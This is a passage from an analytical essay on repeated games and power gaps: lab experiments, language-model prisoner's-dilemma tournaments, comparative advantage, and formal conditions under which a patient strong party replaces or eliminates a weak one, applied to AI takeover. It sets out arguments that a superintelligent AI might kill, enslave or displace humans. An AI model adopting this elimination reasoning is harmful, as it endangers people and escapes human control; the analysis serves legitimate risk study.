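Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that doubt about the partner can have the same effect. Suppose there are ten rounds, and you think your partner either plays tit for tat or always defects. You could defect throughout, or you could cooperate for as long as your partner does and defect in the tenth round whatever happens. Against tit for tat, the second plan earns 32 points instead of 14. Against a constant defector, it earns 9 instead of 10. You would risk 1 point for the chance to gain 18, so cooperating at first is worthwhile if the chance that your partner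 plays tit for tat is more than 1 in 19.

A selfish partner can work this out too, and has good reason to imitate tit for tat to keep you cooperating. Both players may then cooperate for most of the game and defect near the end. Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well.

This kind of doubt does not help the villagers. Even if the landowner suspects they are vengeful enough to repay any injury, L is still zero if they have no means of doing so. Doubt would help them only if the landowner were unsure whether they could retaliate.

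### What people do when the game might continue

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) tested the theory on 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They played the prisoner's dilemma for money, anonymously and on computers, and met each partner in only one repeated game. In half of the sessions, the roll of a four-sided die after each round decided whether the game continued. Once the students had played a few games, they cooperated 9 percent of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27 percent when the chance was one-half and 38 percent when it was three-quarters.

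To test whether people simply cooperate more in longer games, Dal Bó ran other sessions in which everyone knew the number of rounds. In the fourth and last round of these games, 10.6 percent of students cooperated, about the same as in a one-shot game. In games that lasted four rounds on average but might continue after the fourth, 34.6 percent cooperated in that round.

The most exacting test compared two slightly different sets of payoffs, each with a one-half chance of another round. In the first, a player gained 35 points by defecting on a cooperator and could later lose 65 if the partner defected, so δL was 32.5, just too small to outweigh the gain. In the second, the gain was 25 points and the later loss 55, so δL was 27.5, just large enough. Both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds under the first set and 19 percent under the second, though the students had surely not done the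 algebra.

They still didn't cooperate much. Even with a three-quarters chance of continuing, which is high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium under both sets of payoffs, about half of all rounds ended in joint defection. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many such experiments and found that people generally cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but reach high rates only when it remains a good choice even if they are quite unsure what their partner will do.

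The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 show why that doubt matters. Suppose your partner will either follow grim trigger or always defect, and you must choose between the same two strategies. With δ at 0.5, grim trigger is worth choosing only if you are certain your partner will choose it too. With δ at 0.6, you need to think your partner is at least 50 percent likely to choose it, and with δ at 0.9, about 6 percent is enough.

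In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, an earlier experiment by the same two economists, each participant played between 23 and 77 repeated games. Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, people cooperated less and less as they gained experience. This may not carry over to unequal partners, since these players could learn from partners who defected. If it does, a weak party that relies on a strong one's initial goodwill should expect that goodwill to fade.

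### Unequal players

The students had equal power over each other. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) extended the theory to players who differ. In their game, each player receives an endowment every round and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. Each contribution is multiplied by the player's productivity, and everyone shares the result equally. The researchers prove that full cooperation is possible only if every player can expect to lose at least as much in other people's future contributions as they would gain immediately by keeping their own.

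This is δL ≥ c again. Suppose there are two players, each with a productivity of 1.6. A coin in the pot becomes 1.6 coins, of which each player gets 0.8. Contributing a coin therefore costs the contributor 0.2 and gives the partner 0.8. If the two have 100 coins between them, the richer player's position is as follows:

| Richer player's endowment | Gain from contributing nothing (c) | Loss if the partner stops contributing (L) | Cooperation possible if δ is at least |
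|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 75 | 15 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 90 | 18 | 8 | no δ is high enough |

As the gap widens, the richer player has more to gain by keeping everything and less to lose when the poorer one retaliates. Beyond a ratio of four to one, cooperation is impossible, however patient the players are. Hauser and colleagues find more generally that extreme inequality always prevents full cooperation.

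Moderate inequality can help, though, if the richer player is also the more productive one. For example, one player might have 75 coins and the other 25. If the richer player's productivity is 1.9 and the poorer player's is 1.3, c is about 4 coins and L about 16, so cooperation is easy. If the productivities are swapped, c rises to about 26 and L only to about 24, so no amount of patience can sustain cooperation. In an online experiment with similar pairs, contributions were much higher when the richer player was the more productive, and cooperation quickly broke down when the poorer player was.

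The gap in wealth is the same in both arrangements, so wealth alone doesn't determine whether the richer player cooperates. That depends on how much the poorer player can withhold compared with what the richer one has to give up. A poor partner can be safe if the rich one gives up little by cooperating. But a partner with no endowment has nothing to withhold, so a purely selfish player won't give up even a little to cooperate.

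### Language models in repeated games

Researchers have repeated these experiments with language models, partly because they now negotiate and buy things on people's behalf. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which models played against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit for tat. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each model was told the chance that the game would end after any round. More copies of the high scorers entered the next phase.

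| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Only the last row falls below the threshold of 0.5. Gemini almost stopped cooperating there, as the theory predicts for a selfish player, and took over most of the population. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and died out. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the models is too large to be due to chance.

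Other experiments also found that models vary a great deal. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) gave Dal Bó's game to six models. On average, the models cooperated 33 percent of the time when there was no chance of another round, and 38 percent when the chance was one-half or three-quarters. Some models hardly responded to the chance of another round. Claude 3.5 cooperated at least 98 percent of the time in all three conditions, and DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated more than 2 percent of the time.

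Newer models respond more clearly to whether the game might continue, though not to how long it is likely to last. Tewolde and colleagues told models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to maximise their own points in four kinds of dilemma. In one-shot play, nearly all defected. An 80 percent chance of another round raised average payoffs from 0.07 to 0.59, on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation. Changing the chance to 70 or 90 percent made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma, but the theory gives no strong reason to expect a difference, because the threshold for sustaining cooperation with these payoffs is 50 percent.

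Varying the discount factor over a wider range does seem to matter. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate (2026)*, agents could gossip about each other and decided whether to help. Most models, especially those trained to reason, helped more as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.99. The effect also depends on the type of game. In *Coopshift (2026)*, models restrained their use of a shared resource by about 15 percentage points more when told another round was 99 percent likely than when told the round was the last. The same instructions hardly changed their average contributions to a public good.

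These experiments come closest to the landowner's position in the last round of a game with a known end, because the partner can no longer respond. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in ten-round games. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round of such games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, much as Kreps and colleagues would predict. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth.

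Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that it may just not have applied backward induction. Claude may also have cooperated in the last round to repay its partner for earlier cooperation, since over the whole game it cooperated 93 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated and only 5 percent after its partner had defected. The villagers, however, have never been able to do anything for the landowner that would call for repayment.

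## What counts as having nothing to trade

The villagers below the sluice have nothing to offer by stipulation. Anyone applying the example to a real weak party has to check whether it also has nothing to offer, which is difficult even when the weak party is ants.

### What ants could sell

"We don't trade with ants" is a common reply to people who hope that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would trade with us instead of killing us. The thought is that ants have nothing we want, and that if they did, we would take it. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) argues that this is wrong about ants. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chase other insects off crops, look for smoke inside walls and carry glue into cracks. We can get almost none of this by force, because the most we can do is kill the ants and take their dirt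 and crumbs.

Ants would also be cheap to hire. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so feeding a colony of a million would take 2 kilograms of sugar a day, or about $3. Grace raises this to $5 to give the ants a reason to stop foraging for themselves. Based on how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she guesses that such a colony could move 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs that fall on the floor of a small cafeteria. Light cleaning by people costs around $35 an hour in the United States.

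Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a bargain for five minutes. An AI could talk to us, so the main obstacle to our trading with ants would not stop an AI from trading with humans.

*Comparative advantage and AI*, a post from November 2025, argues that language may not be enough for trade. An ant that could speak still couldn't find out whether China was building new submarines, because it wouldn't understand the question. Humans might be just as unable to understand what a superintelligence wanted. It adds that people can't build ants, or reliable robots that small, whereas a superintelligence could build whatever workers it needed.

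The point about understanding seems weak, since many of the jobs Grace lists need very little of it, but the one about building workers is much stronger. Ant labor would be valuable to us because we can't make a substitute, but Grace accepts that AI systems will probably do everything humans do at some point. Humans would then be less useful to them than ants could be to us, though she adds that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful.

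Even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way. If ants understood that leaving the kitchen would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. But we would never pay the ants more to leave than we would spend on poison to get rid of them.

A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* argues that supplying mosquitoes with stored animal blood in return for an end to biting would be cheaper than exterminating them, and that only their inability to make agreements prevents such a deal. Better technology might make extermination cheaper, but it might make stored blood cheaper too. Another commenter replied that a superintelligence would have to spend resources on killing humans only once, and could then use the energy they had been consuming essentially forever.

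### Comparative advantage

A party that is worse at producing everything can still have something to trade. In the nineteenth century, David Ricardo explained how two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them produces every good more efficiently. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* illustrates this with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns.

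| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, it spends 8 more hours on buns and saves 9 hours on hot dogs. Sylvania spends 15 more hours on hot dogs and saves 20 hours on buns. Freedonia's total falls to 25 hours and Sylvania's to 45.

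Both gain from trade because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. Freedonia could make 22.5 buns in the 6 hours it needs for 10 hot dogs, while Sylvania could make only 15 in the 10 hours it needs. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hot dog, and economists say it has a comparative advantage in hot dogs, although it is slower at making them.

Ricardo's result compares trading with being left alone, so it doesn't cover cases where a strong party can take what it wants. This weakens the argument some economists make from comparative advantage, that people will always have useful work however capable machines become. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* describes a dictator of England who conquers Portugal instead of trading with it. The dictator would still do well to have each country make what it is relatively good at, but whether the Portuguese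 benefited would depend on what the dictator wanted. Portugal would die if it refused, whereas a country that refuses a deal in Ricardo's model supports itself.

European colonists in North America traded with native people and also stole from them. Another commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* points to the trade in furs and deerskins, and to wampum, shell beads that were at times legal currency in Massachusetts. The post's author thinks this trade was minor compared with the theft. Yudkowsky explains the theft by saying that native people's labor was not necessarily worth more to the colonists than their land. If so, native people had plenty to trade, but that didn't protect them because the colonists had more to gain by taking their land.

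### Where the gain disappears

Comparative advantage also doesn't account for the cost of keeping a worker alive. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives the example of a farmer with a horse and a tractor. In a day, the horse can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and the tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre plowed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in plowing.

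The farmer has three acres to plow each day and sells any spare hauling. Without the horse, the tractor plows for three-fifths of the day and hauls 20 ton-miles in the rest. If the horse plows one of the acres, the tractor can haul 30. The horse adds 10 ton-miles of hauling a day, and if that hauling sells for less than the horse's upkeep costs, the farmer is better off without the horse.

For a long time, new technology increased the demand for horses. Railways reduced the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to 1 in about three years, but horses were needed to carry goods and passengers to and from the stations, and the number working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Then the internal combustion engine replaced horses in nearly all their work. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to keep, but not cheap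 enough to compete with engines. By 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen 85 percent from its peak.

The landowner can do the same calculation. Suppose the villagers learn to weave, and their cloth is worth 6 coins a year to the estate. Opening the sluice still costs 2 coins, and the villagers ask only for the water.

| Situation | Landowner's yearly gain from sparing the village |
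|---|---|
| The estate wants the cloth | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Checking and carting the cloth costs 1 coin | 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 |
| A merchant also offers the same cloth for 2.5 coins | 2.5 − 2 − 1 = −0.5 |
| There is no merchant, but a mill that uses the village's water would earn 7 coins | 6 − 7 − 1 = −2 |

The carting is a transaction cost, which is what it takes to make a deal and see it through. Such costs can exceed the value of the work. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* asks what you should pay a toddler who offers to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. The toddler has fewer other uses for the time than you do, but the wasted ingredients could be worth more than the help.

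A buyer won't pay more for something than the cheapest other supplier charges. Yudkowsky compares humans who hope to buy sunlight from a superintelligence to someone who plans to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Arnault can get a cookie elsewhere for less, however much he wants one. Workers who can be copied would make such competition severe. A commenter on *What about the horses* estimates that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes.

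The mill changes the cost of restraint itself. Sparing the village used to cost the landowner 2 coins because nothing more profitable could be done with the water, and now it costs 7. The villagers weave as well as before. Nate Soares applies this reasoning to people in *But why would the AI kill us?*, partly in reply to Grace. A sufficiently capable AI, he argues, will stop trading with you once it can "rearrange your atoms into an even better trading partner". In his view, humans haven't done this to cows partly because we don't yet know how to turn a cow's parts into something more useful than a cow. (Soares also expects an AI to kill humans to stop them from building a rival, whatever their work is worth.)

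Replacement usually has a one-off cost, so it appeals most to the patient. The mill earns 7 coins a year, 2 more than the cloth earns after carting. Those 2 extra coins a year are worth 20 coins today to a landowner with δ = 0.9, and 200 to one with δ = 0.99. If the mill costs 30 coins to build, only the second landowner will replace the village with it.

Sparing humans might still be worthwhile for an AI if it took almost none of the AI's resources. Yudkowsky calculates that a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 ten-billionths of the energy it could collect by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. In the comments on Soares's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. With so little to gain, a trivial service from humans or the faintest concern for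 them would be enough reason to spare them. But the AI would still need some reason. Yudkowsky compares the lost sunlight to $77 of Arnault's $170 billion fortune, an amount Arnault doesn't give to everyone who asks.

### A ruler with a stake in the harvest

The economist Henry Thompson is more hopeful in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). He imagines an AI that cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own, to make paperclips. He then removes the humans' protections one at a time.

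At first, a human government can still punish an AI for stealing zinc, for example by limiting its electricity. Punishing the AI also harms the humans, so the AI will believe the threat only if letting the theft pass would harm them more. In that case it buys the zinc; otherwise it steals it, and the humans put up with the loss, as societies put up with some crime.

Next, the AI becomes too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control other regions. If it takes everything, some of the humans move to a rival that takes less, and they bring their capacity to produce zinc with them. Write S for what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything, s for what it gets in each later year, and T for what it gets every year if it takes only enough that people stay. (This T is not the temptation payoff from the prisoner's dilemma.) Thompson assumes that S is larger than T and T is larger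 than s. Taking moderately is worth T/(1 − δ) today, and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI shows restraint if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

This is the condition δL ≥ c again. Here c is S − T, the amount given up through restraint, and L is S − s, the drop in yearly takings. For example, if S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, moderation is at least as good as plunder when δ is at least 0.5. With δ at 0.9, moderation is worth 60 and plunder 28. With δ at 0.3, plunder is slightly better.

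Thompson then removes the rivals, so the humans have nowhere to go. The inequality stays the same, but s is now low because people who lose everything they produce have no reason to produce much next year. A patient AI therefore taxes them instead of plundering them.

This argument comes from Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), which explains why many people in 1920s China preferred a warlord who taxed them heavily every year to bandits who robbed them and left. A "stationary bandit" has a stake in what his victims will produce later, so he leaves them enough to make work worthwhile, keeps other thieves away, and even pays for public goods such as law and order. A ruler who collects a third of any increase in income will keep spending on public goods as long as each coin spent raises the country's income by at least three. Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher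 who protects and waters his cattle. The comparison is only partly reassuring for the weak party, because ranchers also slaughter their cattle.

The ruler's stake limits taxes only when they start to reduce his own revenue. Olson thinks the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain took as much as they could. Thompson accepts that an AI might enslave people on the same reasoning, and that it would feed, educate and heal them if that raised their output. By this logic, the AI would have no reason to feed people who could never produce enough to cover their keep. Infants might be worth feeding as an investment, but many people who are old or severely disabled would not.

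Olson's ruler also has to be patient. A ruler who expects to last only a year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. Thompson expects an AI to be very patient because it has no natural lifespan. But Olson blames short horizons on insecure power as well as on the lack of an heir, and an immortal ruler can still be overthrown. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) questions Olson's more basic assumption that a ruler acts something like a profit-maximizing business, which is a poor description of Stalin or Mao.

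### Payment before the goods exist

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI gets only one chance to take from the humans, so it has no stake in what they produce later. The humans can still protect themselves by having little to steal. The idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson, who found people doing this in nineteenth-century Africa.

*Trading with Bandits* (Leeson, 2007) studies caravans that collected ivory, rubber and beeswax from villages in the interior of west central Africa. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people. The caravans controlled the supply of guns, and they could rob a village and leave before anyone organized a pursuit. The villagers couldn't move, so refusing to deal with a violent caravan wouldn't stop it from coming back.

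The villagers kept their stores small instead. They left the rubber in the forest and the tusks on the elephants until a caravan paid in advance. The caravan then had to wait months or even years for the goods. It couldn't easily take back its payment, since by then the villagers had usually drunk the alcohol, smoked the tobacco and used the cloth. Because the villagers owed them goods, the caravans also had a reason to keep them alive and protect them from other caravans.

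Thompson gives the same choice to the AI. It moves on if the humans have produced only enough to live on, because stealing so little isn't worth the trouble. If moving on is worth 3 and the zinc it could order is worth 6 on delivery, the AI will pay in advance as long as it values a delivery next period at least half as much as one today. The humans deliver because the AI would otherwise take what little they have. The game has two stages, and the AI must come back for the second, although Thompson calls it a one-shot game.

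Leeson's evidence, from the reports of about 20 European travelers, also shows where the method fails. Villagers could leave rubber in the forest, but when caravans wanted slaves, they could seize the villagers themselves. References to villages selling on credit are rare in the first half of the century and become common only after Portugal's colony of Angola abolished the slave trade in 1836 and slavery in 1858, as caravans turned to ivory, rubber and wax. Impatient caravans also robbed villages that held much of their wealth in livestock or slaves.

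The method also works only if the strong party can't force people to work. The caravans left after each visit, so they couldn't supervise the rubber collectors. A superintelligence that could watch everyone all the time might need fewer resources to threaten people than to pay them in advance.

### What Thompson's cases assume

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, is an equilibrium only if humans can't impose credible sanctions, humans can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

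No amount of patience makes the landowner open the sluice. Taking everything yields 10 coins every year, so S and s are equal and the left side of Thompson's inequality is zero. This is a counterexample to Thompson's reasoning, which implies that a patient landowner should spare the villagers because they can't punish or leave.

Thompson rules this case out by assuming that s is smaller than T, which means that the AI loses something it wants if it ruins the humans. The humans in each case can take the zinc back, produce it elsewhere, produce less of it, or refuse to produce it until someone pays. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would want their output because of comparative advantage. Even if it could make zinc better than people can, its computing power might be better spent on interstellar engineering.

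That may be true for a while, but it faces all the problems that the horse faced. Thompson's model also doesn't give the AI the option to clear the humans away and use their land and energy for machines. Suppose we add that option, and the machines yield 7 a year after a one-off setup cost, compared with 6 from taxing humans. A sufficiently patient AI will choose the machines, however high the setup cost. Thompson's list therefore needs a fourth entry, that the humans' output is worth less to the AI than what it could get by replacing them. When that holds, the AI's patience no longer protects the humans and may lead it to replace them.

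### Bribing an indifferent AI

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, perhaps by polluting the air. He suggests that people could pay it to do less harm, following the economist Ronald Coase's analysis of such bargains. If a factory saves $20 by not filtering its smoke and the smoke costs its neighbors $100, the neighbors can pay the factory any amount between those sums to filter it, and both will be better off. Thompson adds that the greater the harm, the more reason people have to find a way to pay.

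Victims have sometimes struck bargains of this sort with people who could simply have robbed them. Leeson and Nowrasteh's *Efficient Plunder* describes how privateers, who had government permission to attack enemy merchant ships, negotiated ransoms for the ships they captured. But these merchants did have something to trade, because they had money and the privateers wanted it.

The factory's owner wants money too, but an AI that is truly indifferent to everything humans have would not accept $20 or $20 million. Greater harm makes people willing to pay more, but it doesn't give them anything the AI wants. The villagers, likewise, would give anything for the water but have nothing the landowner wants. Thompson's condition that the terms be cheap enough to define and enforce doesn't solve this problem. The proposal could work with an AI that has some small use for people, such as for knowledge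 that only they have or for their agreement to stay out of its way. That AI would not be indifferent, but it would give people no more in return than it would have to give up to get the same thing without them.

### A definition

A weak party has nothing to trade with a particular strong party if nothing it could agree to do, or stop doing, would leave the strong party better off than it could be without that agreement. The strong party might do at least as well without the agreement by using force, going to another supplier, or replacing the weak party with something more useful.

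By this definition, ants have nothing to trade with us despite their abilities, because they can't agree to anything. Neither does a slave whose owner can compel every task, though the owner may still have reason to feed the slave. Being useful can keep a weak party alive, but that party can bargain only over what it can withhold. The definition also applies to a particular pair of parties. A powerful agent may be able to replace one weaver easily but not the whole village, so people with nothing to trade individually may have a good deal to trade as a group.

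Few adults who can communicate fully meet this definition, because it is hard to force people to do their best work, and nearly everyone can at least offer not to interfere. Infants meet it in relation to strangers, and most wild animals meet it in relation to humans. People born two centuries from now meet it in relation to us, because they can do nothing for anyone alive today.

Having too little to trade is much more common than having nothing. A weak party has too little when its cooperation is worth something, but less than what the strong party gives up by making the deal and restraining itself. This can happen without the weak party becoming any less capable, because both the value of its cooperation and what the strong party gives up by sparing it depend on what else the strong party can do. An American farm horse could pull as much in 1950 as in 1900, but by 1950 farmers could use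 tractors instead.

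## How a large power gap turns a repeated game into a one-shot one

A strong party may get rid of a weak one because something more useful can take its place, as tractors replaced horses, or because the weak party causes trouble. When the villagers could cost the landowner 5 coins a year by breaking fences, any landowner with δ of at least 0.4 did best to open the sluice.

That result rests on the assumption that the villagers will still be there next spring, as able to break fences as before. Standard results about repeated games likewise assume that one player's action today can change what the others choose tomorrow, but not the options available to them. For example, a prisoner who defects against a partner playing grim trigger will find that partner still there in the next round, and hostile.

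Suppose the landowner can also pay a gang 15 coins, once, to drive the villagers out of the valley for good. In today's coins, the landowner's three policies are worth:

| δ | Open the sluice every year | Keep the water and lose fences | Drive the villagers out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11.4 | 12.1 | −0.7 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 17.5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 55 | 85 |

An impatient landowner keeps the water and puts up with the broken fences. A very patient one hires the gang, because 2 extra coins a year forever are worth more to him than 15 coins now. Only a landowner in between, with δ from 0.4 to about 0.87, opens the sluice. If the villagers couldn't break fences, keeping the water would cost nothing, so no landowner would pay for a gang, and the villagers would go hungry but keep their homes.

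The gang gives the landowner the option of elimination, a move by which one party permanently removes the other's ability to act and so ends the game between them. Elimination needn't involve killing anyone, since confiscating every weapon and tool might be enough. Once the strong party has this option, it chooses how many rounds are played. The two sides may have dealt with each other for forty years, but the landowner now faces a single choice between continuing to deal with the villagers and eliminating them. Threats of later retaliation can't deter elimination, because the villagers couldn't carry them out afterward.

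### When attack pays

The gang was certain to succeed, but an attack on a party with some power to resist may fail. In a more general case, two parties share a prize worth V in every period. If they settle, then each period the strong party gets a share s of the prize and spends a on guarding against the weak party. If it attacks, it spends K once. With probability p it wins, has all of V from then on, and no longer needs to guard against anyone. Otherwise it gets nothing from then on.

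Settling forever is worth (sV − a)/(1 − δ) today, and attacking is worth pV/(1 − δ) − K. Multiply both by 1 − δ, and attack pays if

pV − (sV − a) > (1 − δ)K

The left side is the average gain per period from having attacked. The right side is what the attacker loses by attacking, spread over all later periods.

Suppose V is 10, s is 0.7, a is 1, p is 0.9 and K is 12. Settling brings the strong party 7 − 1 = 6 a period, and attacking brings an average of 0.9 × 10 = 9 a period before K is subtracted. Attacking is better when the difference of 3 exceeds (1 − δ) × 12, which happens when δ is above 0.75. With δ at 0.5, settling is worth 12 in total and attacking is worth 6. With δ at 0.9, settling is worth 60 and attacking is worth 78.

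A more patient agent has more reason to attack, just as it had more reason to replace the village with a mill, because an attacker suffers losses now and gains later. The order is reversed for a defector in the prisoner's dilemma.

This holds only if the left side is positive. If p were 0.5 in the example, attacking would bring an average of 5 a period, less than the 6 from settling, and no amount of patience could make it worthwhile. Patience can favor attack only if the strong party has a better than 60 percent chance of winning, so the ordinary results may still hold between rough equals who split the prize sensibly.

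But s and p are unlikely to be independent, because a party that would probably win a fight can usually demand most of the prize without one. If its share equals its chance of winning, pV and sV cancel and the left side is a. Attacking is then worthwhile if a > (1 − δ)K, and the only reason to attack is to avoid the cost of keeping watch. In the example, this raises the threshold from 0.75 to about 0.92.

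A powerful agent has little reason to attack a weak party that takes almost nothing and needs no guarding. Suppose the weak party uses a five-hundredth of the prize, so that s is 0.998, and a is zero. If an attack has a real chance of failing, say one in ten, it is never worthwhile. Even if success is certain, the gain is only 0.02 a period, and with K at 12, attacking is worthwhile only if δ is above 0.998.

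However, K probably shrinks too. Removing a helpless party may take very little effort, and if K is 0.1 instead of 12, the threshold falls back to 0.8. A wider gap makes victory surer and easier but also makes the weak party less of a nuisance, and the formula doesn't determine which effect is bigger. A harmless party is safe from a very strong one only if leaving it alone takes even less effort than removing it.

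### Patience and conflict in the laboratory

The economists Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, modeled parties in conflict over time and found that they waste more when they value the future more, when their resources can grow faster, and when conflict is more effective. In *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) modeled how war can break out even between parties who know everything about each other, because winning now gives a party an advantage later.

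McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, put a version of the idea to the test. In their model, two sides must pay for arms in every period as long as they both survive, and they can't make a binding agreement to stop. Fighting destroys part of the prize in the first period, but the winner never has to arm again. Write D for what the fight destroys and E for what the two sides together spend on arms each period. They fight if

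δ > D/(D + E)

Neither side's chance of winning appears in this formula. The stronger side can take a share that reflects its strength, so a power gap changes how much each side gets in a settlement without making a settlement less likely. As in the case where s equals p, war results from the expense of staying armed.

Seventy-two students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played in pairs for a prize of 100 points a round. Each spent 30 points on arms and then chose to split the prize or fight for it. The instructions used the neutral words "split" and "flip" for these choices. If either player chose to fight, 30 points were lost and the computer picked the winner at random. The winner got 100 points in every later round and the loser got nothing. Here the threshold is 30/90, or one-third.

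| Chance of another round | Expected points each from splitting | Expected points each from fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 3/4 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Dal Bó had used the same three probabilities at the same university, and in that experiment students cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue. The difference is that players in Dal Bó's game could not get rid of a partner. The jump from zero is not due to chance, though the small rise between one-half and three-quarters may be.

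Every pair in the experiment was evenly matched, so it provides only limited evidence about weak parties. It also left out the best outcome, in which two players trust each other enough to stop arming. They would get 50 points a round, worth 200 when the chance of another round is three-quarters, compared with 155 from fighting. In *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, an earlier version of the paper, McBride and Skaperdas (2009) accept that such an equilibrium might exist alongside the one with conflict. But each player would have to trust the other not to rearm in secret, and an unarmed player who misjudged this would have no later round in which to retaliate.

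The 2009 version also has a historical example with a real power gap. Near the end of the Second World War, the Allies fought on at great cost even though they were clearly winning and Japan was seeking terms. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that the Allies wanted to rule out any comeback like Germany's after the First World War, which was plausibly one motive among several. The Allies then occupied and disarmed Germany and Japan and helped to rebuild them, so a victor who wants the game to end doesn't necessarily want the loser to disappear.

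### What if the fight ruins the prize?

In that experiment, fighting destroyed 30 points no matter how heavily armed the players were. In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues (including Peter Leeson, who wrote about the caravans) object that this treats a fight with fists as being as destructive as one with tanks. If heavier arms do more damage, then the arms purchases that use up resources in peacetime also make war more destructive.

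In one experiment, 108 students at George Mason University played in pairs. Each could buy up to five units of arms, at 10 experimental dollars a unit, before choosing whether to share a prize of 100 or fight over it. A player's share, or chance of winning a fight, depended on how many of the pair's arms that player held. After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another. Students chose to fight 72.4 percent of the time when a fight always destroyed 10 dollars of the prize, and 37.5 percent of the time when it destroyed 10 dollars for each unit of arms.

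However, the second kind of fight was also far more destructive. Players in that condition bought about three units each, so a typical fight would have destroyed around 60 dollars of the prize instead of 10, and destroyed it for every later round too. The experiment is convincing evidence that people fight less when fighting ruins what they are fighting over, but weaker evidence that the link between arms and damage matters in itself. In the model behind the experiment, more rounds still favor conflict.

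The prospect of a destructive fight does little to protect a very weak party. It can't afford many arms, and the strong party doesn't need many to beat it, so the fight may do hardly any damage. A gang can clear a village without harming the stream it wants. Destruction protects the weak only when they can spoil what the strong party wants, for example by poisoning the water as they leave, and a party with that power to hurt isn't entirely weak.

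### A weak party that may grow strong

So far we have assumed that the balance of power changes only if somebody attacks. A strong party may have more reason to attack if the weak one is going to catch up.

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard model of this in 1995, and Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, sets it out and tests it. A rising party and a declining one divide a prize of size 1 in every period. The rising party proposes a division, and the declining one accepts it or goes to war at a cost of c_w. Whoever wins the war keeps the whole prize from then on. The rising party's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and a higher number, p₂, in every later one. The declining party attacks at once if

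δp₂ − p₁ > c_w(1 − δ)²

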